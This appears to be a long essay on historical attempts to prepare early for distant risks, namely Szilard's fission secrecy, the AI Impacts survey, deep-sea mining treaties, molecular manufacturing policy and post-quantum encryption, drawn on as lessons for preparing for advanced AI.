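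Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute much of this. They simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data and found that his graphite really was poor. It contained about 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, compared with 1.4 in the graphite the Americans eventually made for their first reactor. Bothe reported an absorption figure of 7.5 millibarns for pure carbon, where a higher number means more neutrons lost. Fermi had found 3.0, and the modern figure is about 3.15. Park and colleagues think Fermi got so close by mistake, because the commercial graphite he used should have given a higher result. When physicists in Chicago repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

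The Germans also learned about the boron, which Wilhelm Hanle reported in April 1941. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the problem but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Good graphite starts with petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. The Americans found an unusually pure supply in Pennsylvania and had the wartime authority to take over the production lines of the largest graphite maker.

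If Fermi had published, Bothe would have had a reason to suspect his sample, but he would still have had no coke. The Germans had also already set aside a roughly correct figure, the 3 that Werner Heisenberg predicted in 1939. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans wanted 250 tons. The secret may have delayed Germany somewhat, but probably much less than the popular story implies. MIRI similarly thinks that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because that project fell far behind for other reasons.

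Secrecy also hindered the people it was meant to help. Weart points out that the British, following French scientists who had escaped to England, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and that Fermi's result could have redirected their work. Secrecy caused similar problems in Germany, where the army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's findings.

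### Why early action was possible, and what nearly stopped it

Szilard's campaign had unusual advantages. The danger depended on one number, which a physicist could begin to check in an afternoon. In March 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were running the crucial experiment, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. The campaign also placed little burden on scientists, who only had to wait before publishing.

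Breit's scheme was also quick to set up. In the inequality W ≥ D + L, its lead time (L) was a few weeks, while the warning time (W), from the news of fission to the first bomb test, was about six and a half years. Hanson would say that such a measure can wait for the warning, and in this case he would be right. Szilard's 1934 patent was the truly early action, and its main benefit was to keep him thinking about the problem, in effect as a one-person version of Hanson's small tracking group.

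The delay before people acted (D) caused the harm. About seventeen months passed between Szilard's first appeal at Columbia and Breit's scheme, during which the French paper prompted official research abroad. Szilard had predicted this delay in 1935, when he wrote that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

His colleagues had decent reasons for doubt. Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb was unlikely for many years, if ever. They were judging by the only design they knew, which would have needed tons of natural uranium, and they were right about that design. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating out uranium's rare, easily split form.

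The government was slower still. Wellerstein argues that Einstein's letter had little effect on when the Americans built the bomb. He places the turning point in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build, and an emissary persuaded Vannevar Bush of this. Bush ran much of America's wartime research.

Biologists later showed that scientists can hold back with much less argument when the danger is close and their leaders believe in it. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Everyone complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety guidelines. The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, though laboratories did become safer. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) found that the organisers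 included some of the field's most respected scientists, and that they were worried about experiments already on the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but it provides almost no evidence about preparing decades ahead.

### The AI Impacts survey

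Szilard's luck with the details would matter less if there were many similar cases. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases in which people had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without much support from other scientists, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their work was succeeding. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had proposed most of these criteria as features of work on AI risk that make it look unlikely to succeed.

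The team collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. Rick Korzekwa then spent about 30 minutes on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The overall score is a weighted average of these ratings.

| Criterion | What earns a high rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
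| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complexity | The solution depended on a complicated prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | They could not reuse an old solution | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists supported the effort | 2 |
| Specificity | The solution was useful for little else | 2 |

The first two criteria carry 30 of the 44 units of weight. For comparison, Korzekwa also scored two cases that Grace had studied in depth. Szilard's campaign scored 7.24 and Asilomar scored 5.70.

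None of the new cases scored higher than Szilard, and AI Impacts concluded that it had found no other clear example. The closest was antibiotic resistance, at 7.11. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant microbes, and AI Impacts says this was more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance. That overstates the lead time, since doctors were already finding penicillin-resistant staphylococci in the 1940s. A project on quantum-safe encryption scored 6.80. AI Impacts thought proper study might show that six of the cases were real examples.

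An effort can score highly even if its warning was wrong or its action did not help. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's book about overpopulation, scored 5.99 although AI Impacts considers its predictions inaccurate. At the low end, Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol scored 3.74, largely because the harm already existed.

AI Impacts reports that the cases fell furthest short on years in advance and on feedback. The shortfall on years in advance comes from that criterion's heavy weight, because in the unweighted ratings the cases did better on it than on any other. The feedback result is more robust. The average rating was 3.8 and no case got more than 7, so people preparing for a threat nearly always had some way to learn. Before Katrina, planners could study earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against invasion, could watch other countries' wars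 to see which weapons and tactics worked.

AI Impacts offers two interpretations. Feedback may be available in most situations, including some that look hopeless at first, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect feedback too. Or AI may be a rare exception. Some people argue this because they think the first serious failure to control a very capable system could leave no chance to try again.

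The survey doesn't show which is right, partly because "feedback" covers different things. Grace points out that people can learn from an intermediate quantity even if the disaster never happens. For example, someone worried that climate change will stop an ocean current can measure carbon dioxide. Szilard had this kind of feedback. He couldn't tell whether secrecy would prevent a German bomb until the war was nearly over, but he learned within a week in 1939 that the French would not cooperate, and he could try again. AI researchers could get plenty of feedback on whether a safety technique works on today's systems but very little on whether it will work on much more capable ones.

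The scores deserve little weight. One person assigned them all, and his high estimate for a case averaged 80 percent above his low one. More than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's score, so a few more hours of reading could have changed the order. Szilard also got a single score for everything he did, although he filed his patent eleven years before the bomb and began his more effective campaign only six years before it.

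Asking friends and searching the internet also favours cases that people remember. It's hard to find people who prepared quietly for a danger that never came, or who tried and failed without anyone noticing. The survey therefore can't show whether early efforts usually fail or whether people seldom make them. A search that began with old predictions could get closer to an answer. It could start with an example Wellerstein gave Grace. At the end of the Second World War, he says, many people predicted wars fought with nuclear rockets but did little about it except invest in the technology.

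## Deep-sea mining rules written decades before the mining

Anyone looking through old predictions would soon find deep-sea mining. Around 1970, many people expected companies to be mining the ocean floor before long, and governments spent years writing a treaty for the industry. No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. Governments dropped most of the treaty's economic rules in 1994, but the organisation they created to apply them still exists.

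### The nodules and the forecast

Prospective miners were interested in manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the seabed, often several kilometres down, and contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. A British expedition on HMS *Challenger* found them in the 1870s. They remained a curiosity until 1965, when John Mero published estimates of how much metal lay on the floor of the Pacific. According to *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002), those figures led many people to conclude that mining might soon be profitable.

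Some people doubted the prospects for deep-sea mining from the start. In February 1968 U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, reported that most people in the business thought the nodules' economic potential was "highly uncertain" and likely to remain so for years, "if not for one or two decades". It remained uncertain for longer than that.

The engineering went fairly well, and in 1978 a consortium lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules from the Pacific in a trial. Four years earlier, the CIA had disguised its attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine as a mining venture, which must have made the industry look closer than it was. But metal prices were weak for much of the 1980s, and mines on land kept up with demand. A forecaster in 1970 could have been about right on the date of the first successful trial and still wrong by more than half a century on the first profitable mine.

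### Why governments started early

No country owned the deep seabed, so it was unclear who could mine it. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson warned against "a new form of colonial competition" for its minerals. The following year Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters be the "common heritage of mankind", with an international agency managing it as a trustee for all countries.

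A good argument for settling the rules before anyone could mine was that countries find it easier to agree on how to share something when they don't know who will gain most from it. An American study group had made the same argument about Antarctica in 1947, when it suggested that an international regime should not be too difficult to set up promptly because no power had yet acquired important interests there.

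Writing the rules before mining began worked for the principles. In December 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state could own any part of the deep seabed, that its resources were the common heritage of mankind, and that a future treaty would govern their use. The vote was 108 to 0, with 14 abstentions.

Writing the rules early did not work for the details, because governments acquired interests as soon as they believed the forecasts of seabed mining. Nandan and colleagues write that the industrial countries wanted a secure supply of metals, except for Australia and Canada, which exported the same metals from mines on land and wanted protection. Developing countries hoped seabed wealth would narrow the gap between rich and poor. They wanted an international authority to do all the mining itself, while some industrial countries wanted an office with little discretion that issued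 licences to companies.

Both camps wrote detailed plans. A draft treaty that the United States submitted in August 1970 included licensing and financial terms, and President Nixon proposed collecting "substantial mineral royalties" to help developing countries.

### What the 1982 rules assumed

The negotiations ran from 1973 to 1982 and produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the Convention calls "the Area". It created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there. It also created a mining company, the Enterprise, to work on the Authority's behalf. A private applicant had to propose a site big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

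To protect mines on land, Article 151 limited how much nickel all seabed miners together could produce. The limit would apply for up to 25 years, starting five years before the first mine opened. Miners could supply an amount equal to all the growth in world demand during those first five years, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If N is world nickel consumption according to its long-run trend, the ceiling for year t was

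ceiling = (N_s − N_b) + 0.6 × (N_t − N_s),

where b is the year before the 25-year period begins and s is the year before mining begins.

Suppose the world uses 700,000 tonnes of nickel in year b, and consumption grows by 3 percent a year. Consumption reaches about 811,000 tonnes in year s, the year before mining begins, and about 941,000 in the fifth year of mining. The ceiling for that fifth year is the 111,000 tonnes of growth between years b and s, plus 60 percent of the 129,000 tonnes of growth since year s. That comes to about 189,000 tonnes, a fifth of world consumption. The Convention set out these rules in great detail before the industry had sold anything, specifying how to fit the trend line and reserving the first 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise.

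Other rules shared the assumption that mining was close and would be very profitable:

| Rule in the 1982 text | What it assumed | What governments did in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on production, tied to nickel demand | Seabed nickel would soon threaten mines on land | Disapplied the ceiling and relied on ordinary trade rules against subsidies |
| Contractors had to offer their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalents on the open market | Companies would soon own valuable methods that nobody would sell | Disapplied the duty, leaving the Enterprise to buy technology or form joint ventures |
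| Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine through loans and guarantees | The mine would earn enough to repay them | Removed the duty and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures |
| Miners owed $1 million a year and a charge that could start at 5 percent of production and rise to 12 percent | There would be large profits to share | Dropped the figures and kept general principles |

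### The refusal and the repair

Governments adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and, like Britain and West Germany, refused to sign. The Reagan administration objected to the production ceiling, the compulsory transfer of technology, and a provision that let other countries later amend the mining rules without American consent.

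A bad forecast was only part of the problem. Nandan and colleagues mainly blame philosophical and ideological differences, since the talks coincided with a campaign by developing countries for a new international economic order. Satya Nandan was an insider who chaired the developing countries' group during the talks and later ran the Authority, but the dates support this account. The forecast still raised the stakes, because delegates would probably have fought less hard over nickel quotas if they had expected no mining before 2026.

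In July 1990 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then UN Secretary-General, opened informal talks to bring the industrial countries into the Convention. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* records that he did so because commercial mining had "receded into the next century", governments had come to favour markets, and relations between them had improved. The negotiators held 15 meetings over four years. The sixtieth ratification, in November 1993, put them under pressure because it meant the Convention would take effect a year later whether or not they had finished.

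They had listed nine problems. They worked out fairly detailed solutions for five, including voting, costs and the Enterprise. They agreed that writing a new set of detailed rules for production limits, compensation for land-based producers and the financial terms of contracts was "neither necessary nor prudent", so they wrote general principles to apply when commercial production was imminent. They dropped the ninth problem, the environment, because they no longer considered it controversial, though environmental harm is now at the centre of the dispute over deep-sea mining.

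In July 1994, the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that overrides Part XI of the Convention on the Law of the Sea wherever the two conflict. The agreement removed Part XI's ceiling on seabed mineral production before commercial mining had begun.

### What lasted, and what is still missing

The revision left the common-heritage principle unchanged. The Authority opened in Kingston, Jamaica, in 1994 and now has about 170 members. In 2000 it adopted rules for exploring for nodules. It signed its first exploration contracts in 2001 and has since signed about 30. Contractors must study seabed life before any mining begins, and the Authority has closed large areas of the Pacific to mining.

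None of this depends much on the price of nickel or the date of the first mine. A survey of seabed animals is useful if mining is five years away, and possibly more useful if it is fifty years away. Ord's distinction between specific research and general capacity applies here, because the Authority could hire biologists without knowing which metals would be scarce, while Article 151's drafters had to guess which would be.

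The arrangement that reserved half of each site was one of the more specific economic provisions, but it survived the 1994 agreement. A subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company later explored reserved areas of the Pacific with the small island state of Nauru as its sponsor.

The Authority still lacks a mining code, the regulations for commercial extraction. The 1994 negotiators postponed the details, but they allowed a member state to require the Authority to finish the regulations within two years if the state reported that one of its companies intended to apply to mine. Nauru did this in June 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 with no code, and members were still negotiating in 2025, divided over issues including payments and environmental protection.

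This is a problem for the view that governments should found an institution early and leave the details until later, because waiting is safe only if they can write the details quickly once they need them. Although the diplomats of 1982 wrote detailed rules too early, their successors may have waited too long. The Authority already had its staff, its members and three decades of drafts, and its lead time (L) was still more than two years.

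The comparison isn't quite fair to the successors, because some governments want a pause on mining and have little reason to hurry. Missing the deadline also did not automatically open the seabed to mining. The Authority must consider an application that arrives before the code is ready, but it doesn't have to approve it.

### The American permit for international waters

The United States accepted the 1994 changes enough to sign the Agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. For mining in international waters, the United States relies on its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress passed during the Convention negotiations. Under this law, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to explore the seabed and permit them to mine it.

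The American government had taken the legal position behind the Act by 1974, when it told the Senate that international law already allowed deep seabed mining as a reasonable use of the high seas. Developing countries replied that the 1970 declaration ruled out mining except under the future regime it provided for.

The Metals Company has revived this argument. It explored for years under contracts from the Authority, but its American subsidiary turned to NOAA in 2025 after President Trump issued an executive order to speed up seabed mining. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the company said it expected a decision on both an exploration licence and a commercial permit by mid-December.

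Conservation groups had already sued NOAA in September for certifying the exploration application, an earlier step in the process. They complain that the agency gave the public none of the relevant documents, including studies of the likely effects, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs.

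### The lease sale in American waters

The seabed off American Samoa lies within US jurisdiction, so the Authority does not regulate it and the 1980 Act does not apply. On 19 November 2026 the Department of the Interior auctioned leases to two areas there, covering 31.5 million acres. A startup, Wetstone U.S. Ventures, made the only bids, as Wieffering (2026) reports in *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*, and paid the minimum of $3 million for each area, or about 19 cents an acre overall.

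Wetstone can now begin preliminary surveys, and nobody else can mine there commercially, but it needs further environmental approval before it can mine. The leases run for an initial 20 years, with royalties of 2 percent for the first five years of production and 5 percent after that, according to Velez Gonzalez (2026), in *American Samoa deep-sea mining lease sale goes ahead*. Like the diplomats in 1982, the department has set a price for minerals before anyone knows what mining them will cost. It chose much lower rates than they did, so if mining proves very profitable, the public will get a small share.

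Three days before the auction, Judge Jill Otake had ruled in Honolulu that the government's review of the risk to endangered species was unlawful. The National Marine Fisheries Service had considered the surveys that would follow the sale but not possible later exploration and mining. Otake wrote that the service "did not even attempt to consider potential effects of post-leasing activities" (Williams, 2026, *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease*). She threw out its finding that the sale was unlikely to harm protected species but did not enjoin the auction.

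The judge required the service to consider the mining's possible effects before the government sold the leases, even though nobody can say exactly what Wetstone's machines would do to the seabed because nobody has built a commercial mine. This early preparation is modest, since officials can describe plausible harms without setting a nickel quota. It's also much easier to refuse a lease than to cancel one.

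The Interior Department's Marine Minerals Administration said that, in response to the ruling, it had begun consulting the fisheries service on another assessment, but it did not delay the sale. The lawyers who won the ruling want the leases voided. A second lawsuit also challenges the environmental review, and in a third, a council of local chiefs disputes the government's authority to auction the waters near their islands.

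### Whether the early start was worth it

The early mining rules took years of diplomacy and helped keep the main industrial countries out of the whole Convention, including its parts on shipping and fishing, for more than a decade. This did less practical harm than it might have, because those countries followed many of the other parts anyway. The United States still hasn't joined, although it obtained most of what it wanted on mining in 1994. The old quotas can't be the only reason, but a treaty without them might have had a better chance in 1982.

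It is harder to show that the rules delayed mining. In 1984 NOAA issued exploration licences under the 1980 Act to four consortia. They did not have to follow Part XI, yet none went on to mine. Banks may have hesitated to lend against rights that most countries rejected, but low metal prices are a simpler explanation.

The best argument for starting early is that people claim resources long before they can use them. Wetstone has just paid $6 million for exclusive rights to an area it may never mine. If governments had waited for the first profitable mine before deciding who owned the deep seabed, companies and their governments could have divided up much of the Pacific by now. The 1970 declaration made such claims harder to defend, and it did not depend on a forecast of nickel demand.

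Governments could perhaps have agreed only to the declaration and a small authority, without quotas. But developing countries had the votes and little reason to trust a promise that richer countries would share the money later. For them, the production ceiling and the Enterprise made the bargain worth accepting. The Authority might not have existed without detailed rules that governments later threw away. The 1994 negotiators also benefited from having a treaty to repair and a deadline, and nobody knows whether they could have built the Authority from nothing.

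NOAA's decision could show how effective the Authority is. The Authority cannot revoke an American permit, but Article 137 of the Convention forbids members to recognise mining rights acquired outside the Convention, and The Metals Company depends on businesses in member countries. The ship it has used to collect nodules belongs to Allseas, a company headquartered in Switzerland, which has been a member since 2009.

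## Molecular manufacturing: a distant risk that policy dropped

The diplomats who set quotas for seabed nickel prepared in detail for an industry that still hasn't arrived, but American and British officials did little to prepare for molecular manufacturing. Around 2000, prominent people warned that machines able to build objects atom by atom might destroy life on Earth. By 2006, officials had turned almost entirely to a nearer problem, the health effects of very small particles. Nobody has built the machines, so the neglect has done little harm so far. This makes it the best example for people who argue that policy should focus on near-term problems.

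### What Drexler proposed

The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper, then in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide until the right ones bond. Drexler's machines would hold a reactive molecule by a kind of handle and press it against a chosen spot on the object they were building. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they join amino acids in a set order to make proteins. Drexler wanted machines that could work in three dimensions and with many more materials. In a factory, other machines would join the small parts into larger ones until they had made products of ordinary size.

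Such a factory would have to correct its own mistakes. Molecules can also form structures without machinery, as water does when it freezes, but this "self-assembly" has no step that catches errors. If each join had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a structure with 100,000 joins would come out perfect about 90 percent of the time. A structure with 10 million joins, far fewer than the number of atoms in a speck of dust, would come out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts.

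Machines that could build almost anything might also build copies of themselves. Drexler warned in 1986 about replicators that escape control, a disaster later called "grey goo". Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the fear in *Wired* in April 2000, arguing that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. According to a briefing for a 2003 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, many experts considered this science fiction, but Joy had energised the debate.

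Companies were meanwhile selling something else under the same name. Neil Jacobstein, who led the drafting of safety guidelines for the field, separated the technologies in roughly this way in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006):

| Technology | What it is | Status in 2006 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials | Passive particles and fibres under 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, such as carbon nanotubes | On sale | People inhale or absorb them |
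| Productive nanosystems | Factories of tiny specialised machines, as Drexler proposed | Possibly more than a decade away | What people make with them, including cheap weapons |
| Autonomous replicators | Machines that carry the tools and instructions to copy themselves | Hypothetical, and unnecessary for manufacturing | Deliberate release by someone who built them as a weapon |

### The question Congress asked

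In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. In the Act, Congress ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study what responsible development of nanotechnology would require. The topics included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. Congress also told officials to consider AI "which exceeds human capacity". Thirteen years later, the White House decided that such concerns should have little effect on policy.

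Congress ordered a second study, on whether "molecular self-assembly", a process that works without Drexler's machines, was feasible for manufacturing. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (National Research Council, 2006) could easily answer yes, because manufacturers already used the process for membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to take up the harder question of factories that build complex systems with molecular precision.

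To make large objects, such a factory would need a very low error rate, high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee agreed that the arguments for this used accepted science. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it. The committee concluded that the eventual speed, efficiency, error rates and range of chemical reactions "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, written about forty years before rockets reached space, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

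The committee did give a rough date for a related technique. At the time, chip factories could draw circuit features 90 nanometres wide. If the smallest feature size kept halving every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s. Eight halvings of 90 nanometres give 0.35, roughly the width of one or two atoms. The committee warned that the trend might not last. Drawing circuits at that scale would also fall far short of building a whole object.

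The National Academies report advised funding experiments to test the theory. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote and prepare for molecular manufacturing, was fairly pleased. Its response, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, called the report "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC".

The Council's reply on responsible development was much narrower than Congress's list. In *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology*, a chapter of the same review, the committee explained that it had focused on current research into health, safety and the environment. The chapter covered toxicity tests, workplace exposure and chemical regulation, but did not discuss self-replicating machines.

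### Why Britain looked at particles

Two years earlier, in July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had narrowed the subject in Britain by publishing *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, which dealt mainly with manufactured nanomaterials. By then, Prince Charles had supported fears of grey goo, Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had alarmed researchers who expected a public backlash, and some campaigners wanted a moratorium.

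Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist in the working group, described the group's reasoning in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009). The physicists dealt with grey goo from first principles. Too little was known about how particles affect human cells to do the same for them, so the group looked for familiar hazards that resembled them. It compared carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin, with asbestos, and rounder particles with air pollution.

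By then Drexler no longer thought molecular manufacturing needed replicators. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, published seven weeks before the British report, he argued that a factory of fixed machines could do it instead. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) describes the paper as an admission. The argument removed the most frightening reason to worry about molecular manufacturing, but not the danger that a factory could produce large quantities of weapons cheaply.

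Seaton thought the British report had prevented a dispute like the one over genetically modified crops. He was less keen than most of his colleagues on the large research programme they requested. A group that meets to study one problem will always ask for more money for it, he wrote, and a medical funder would have to weigh a theoretical risk from particles against pandemics, vaccines, air pollution and alcohol. He was applying the near-term argument to nanoparticles, which were already in products.

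### What the safety money bought

American spending on nanotechnology safety began small. The government planned to spend $38.5 million on it in the 2006 fiscal year, or 3.7 percent of the nanotechnology budget, and a similar amount on ethical, legal and social questions. The campaign group Environmental Defense had asked for at least $100 million a year. Spending on safety research reached about $90 million in 2010, according to the GAO, the federal auditor. The GAO wanted the White House to estimate what the research would cost and report whether it was working. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Nanotechnology 101* puts total spending on safety research from 2006 to 2015 at more than $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* counts about $21.8 billion for all federal nanotechnology research through 2016.

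Britain set aside almost no new money, by Seaton's account, although a substantial research effort started anyway.

The early results justified some concern. Two teams put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats, and both found toxic effects that carbon black, an ordinary fine soot, did not produce. The cause was hard to isolate because the samples also contained metal. One team tested three kinds of nanotube with different amounts of leftover metal, and the other used a nanotube soot that was about a tenth nickel and cobalt. The Council's committee judged in 2006 that nobody could yet assess the risk rigorously, but that it was prudent to protect workers in the meantime.

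Later work supported the comparison with asbestos, at least for some nanotubes. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh found that long nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused asbestos-like inflammation and scarring, while short or tangled ones did not. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. In 2009 neither Seaton nor Andrew Maynard, a leading specialist in the field, knew of anyone harmed by the new materials.

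Maynard also cited a paper in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that identified 45 sites where people were using loose nanoparticles to clean up soil and groundwater. The British report had recommended prohibiting this until researchers knew more, so attention to a near-term risk didn't ensure that people followed the advice.

### The guidelines that stayed voluntary

The Foresight Institute had begun work on the distant risks in February 1999, when twelve people, including Drexler, met in Monterey, California, to write safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. They saw the American rules for recombinant DNA experiments, which followed the Asilomar conference, as evidence that scientists could prepare in advance.

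By the sixth draft, in 2006, Jacobstein's proposals covered factories and replicators separately. Factories needed no autonomous replicators, so developers should avoid making any. Any machine that could copy itself should be unable to evolve or to use living things as raw material. As safeguards, developers could keep the instructions outside the machine and broadcast them to it in encrypted form. They could also make it depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. Researchers, companies and governments would score their own compliance from 0 to 5.

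Jacobstein doubted that safeguards like these would stop a determined attacker, and wanted research on defences that could detect and disable hostile replicators. He also doubted that a ban would work, since the raw material would be carbon, which anyone can get. The group never agreed on a treaty.

Policymakers had opportunities to hear about the guidelines. Ralph Merkle, one of the Monterey group, attached them to his testimony to Congress in 1999, and Jacobstein presented them at the Council's workshop in 2005. The group had hoped that organisations funding nanotechnology research would adopt them, but Jacobstein conceded that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

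The Foresight Institute then tried to maintain technical interest in the subject. Its *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) had contributors from several national laboratories and the research organisation Battelle. Foresight also joined the international committee on nanotechnology standards, where David Forrest found progress "glacial". He reported in *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* that after three years the committee had not ratified a definition of nanotechnology. Foresight has since broadened its work to include AI safety and research on ageing, and Drexler later wrote about advanced AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

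### How much the good outcome proves

An official who ignored the Monterey group in 1999 and funded tests on nanotubes would have little to regret, because the tests found a real hazard to workers and nobody has built the replicators. The history of the guidelines also supports the premise that people know little in advance about what will help. Within about five years, Drexler himself had concluded that manufacturing didn't need the machines that had caused most of the fear.

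The absence of a disaster is weak evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose one adviser in 2006 gave molecular manufacturing a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2026, and another gave it 30 percent. An official who found them equally credible should now favour the first, but only slightly, because both thought it would probably not arrive. Her confidence in the first adviser should rise from 50 percent to about 58 percent. Ignoring a 30 percent chance of catastrophe would have turned out well more often than not, but it would still have been reckless if a cheap precaution could have made a difference.

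It is fairer to judge the decision by what people knew at the time. It made sense to spend most of the safety money on nanomaterials, since workers were already handling them and researchers could measure the effects. The failure to arrange another review of molecular manufacturing is harder to defend. Congress had ordered a "one-time study", and the committee replied that nobody could make a reliable prediction "at this time". That answer was a reason to ask again in five or ten years, but the Act did not require it. A small panel could have monitored the field for a tiny fraction of the $1 billion that went to safety research, much as Hanson recommends for AI.

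The case also counts against the premise that work on present problems builds most of what a distant problem will need. Jacobstein pointed out that nanomaterial safety is separate from the main risks of molecular manufacturing. A laboratory that measures how nanotubes scar a lung learns almost nothing about controlling a factory that makes weapons. Regulators did gain specialists and working groups that could be useful later, but the work needed for the two problems overlaps little.

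The premise that there would be warning looks stronger. Drexler's factory needs tools that nobody has made, and researchers would probably have to demonstrate many of them in laboratories before anyone could build the factory. That should give governments years of notice, provided that somebody is monitoring the research and it continues at roughly its present pace.

AI could speed up progress towards molecular manufacturing. In 1981, Drexler proposed designed proteins as a first step towards molecular machines, and AI has made proteins much easier to design. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structures. These advances shorten one stage of the work, but a protein that folds as intended is still far from a factory, and they don't show that the remaining stages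 are possible.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They list nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that might follow, though they think most preparation for it can wait. They expect progress to speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Molecular manufacturing needs both kinds of work, and in 2006 it lacked the experiments.

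Their forecast concerns research in general and is not evidence that anyone is close to building Drexler's machines, but it weakens the case for relying on a long warning. A technology 40 years away at the old pace would be four years away if research sped up tenfold, and about thirteen if it sped up threefold. Diplomats would not necessarily work faster, and the Law of the Sea negotiations took nine years.

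## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Governments did little to prepare for molecular manufacturing and have lost little by it so far. They have done much more to prepare for quantum computers that could break the encryption banks and websites use. No such computer exists yet, and its arrival date is also unknown. Cryptographers held their first workshop on replacement encryption methods in 2006, and American agencies now have until the end of 2031 to move their most sensitive systems to such methods.

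### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. A bank's website publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the public key contains a number that the bank made by multiplying two primes. In the common version, RSA-2048, that number has 617 digits. Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. Newer systems use elliptic curves, which depend on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and hard to reverse.

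Browsers use public-key cryptography mainly to agree on a key for a faster cipher, which then encrypts everything else. Companies also use it to sign software updates, so a phone can check where an update came from.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Such a computer would store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Nobody had built a useful quantum computer, but cryptographers knew from Shor's result exactly which systems would fail and could check new ones against his algorithm, while people preparing for general AI have nothing as precise.

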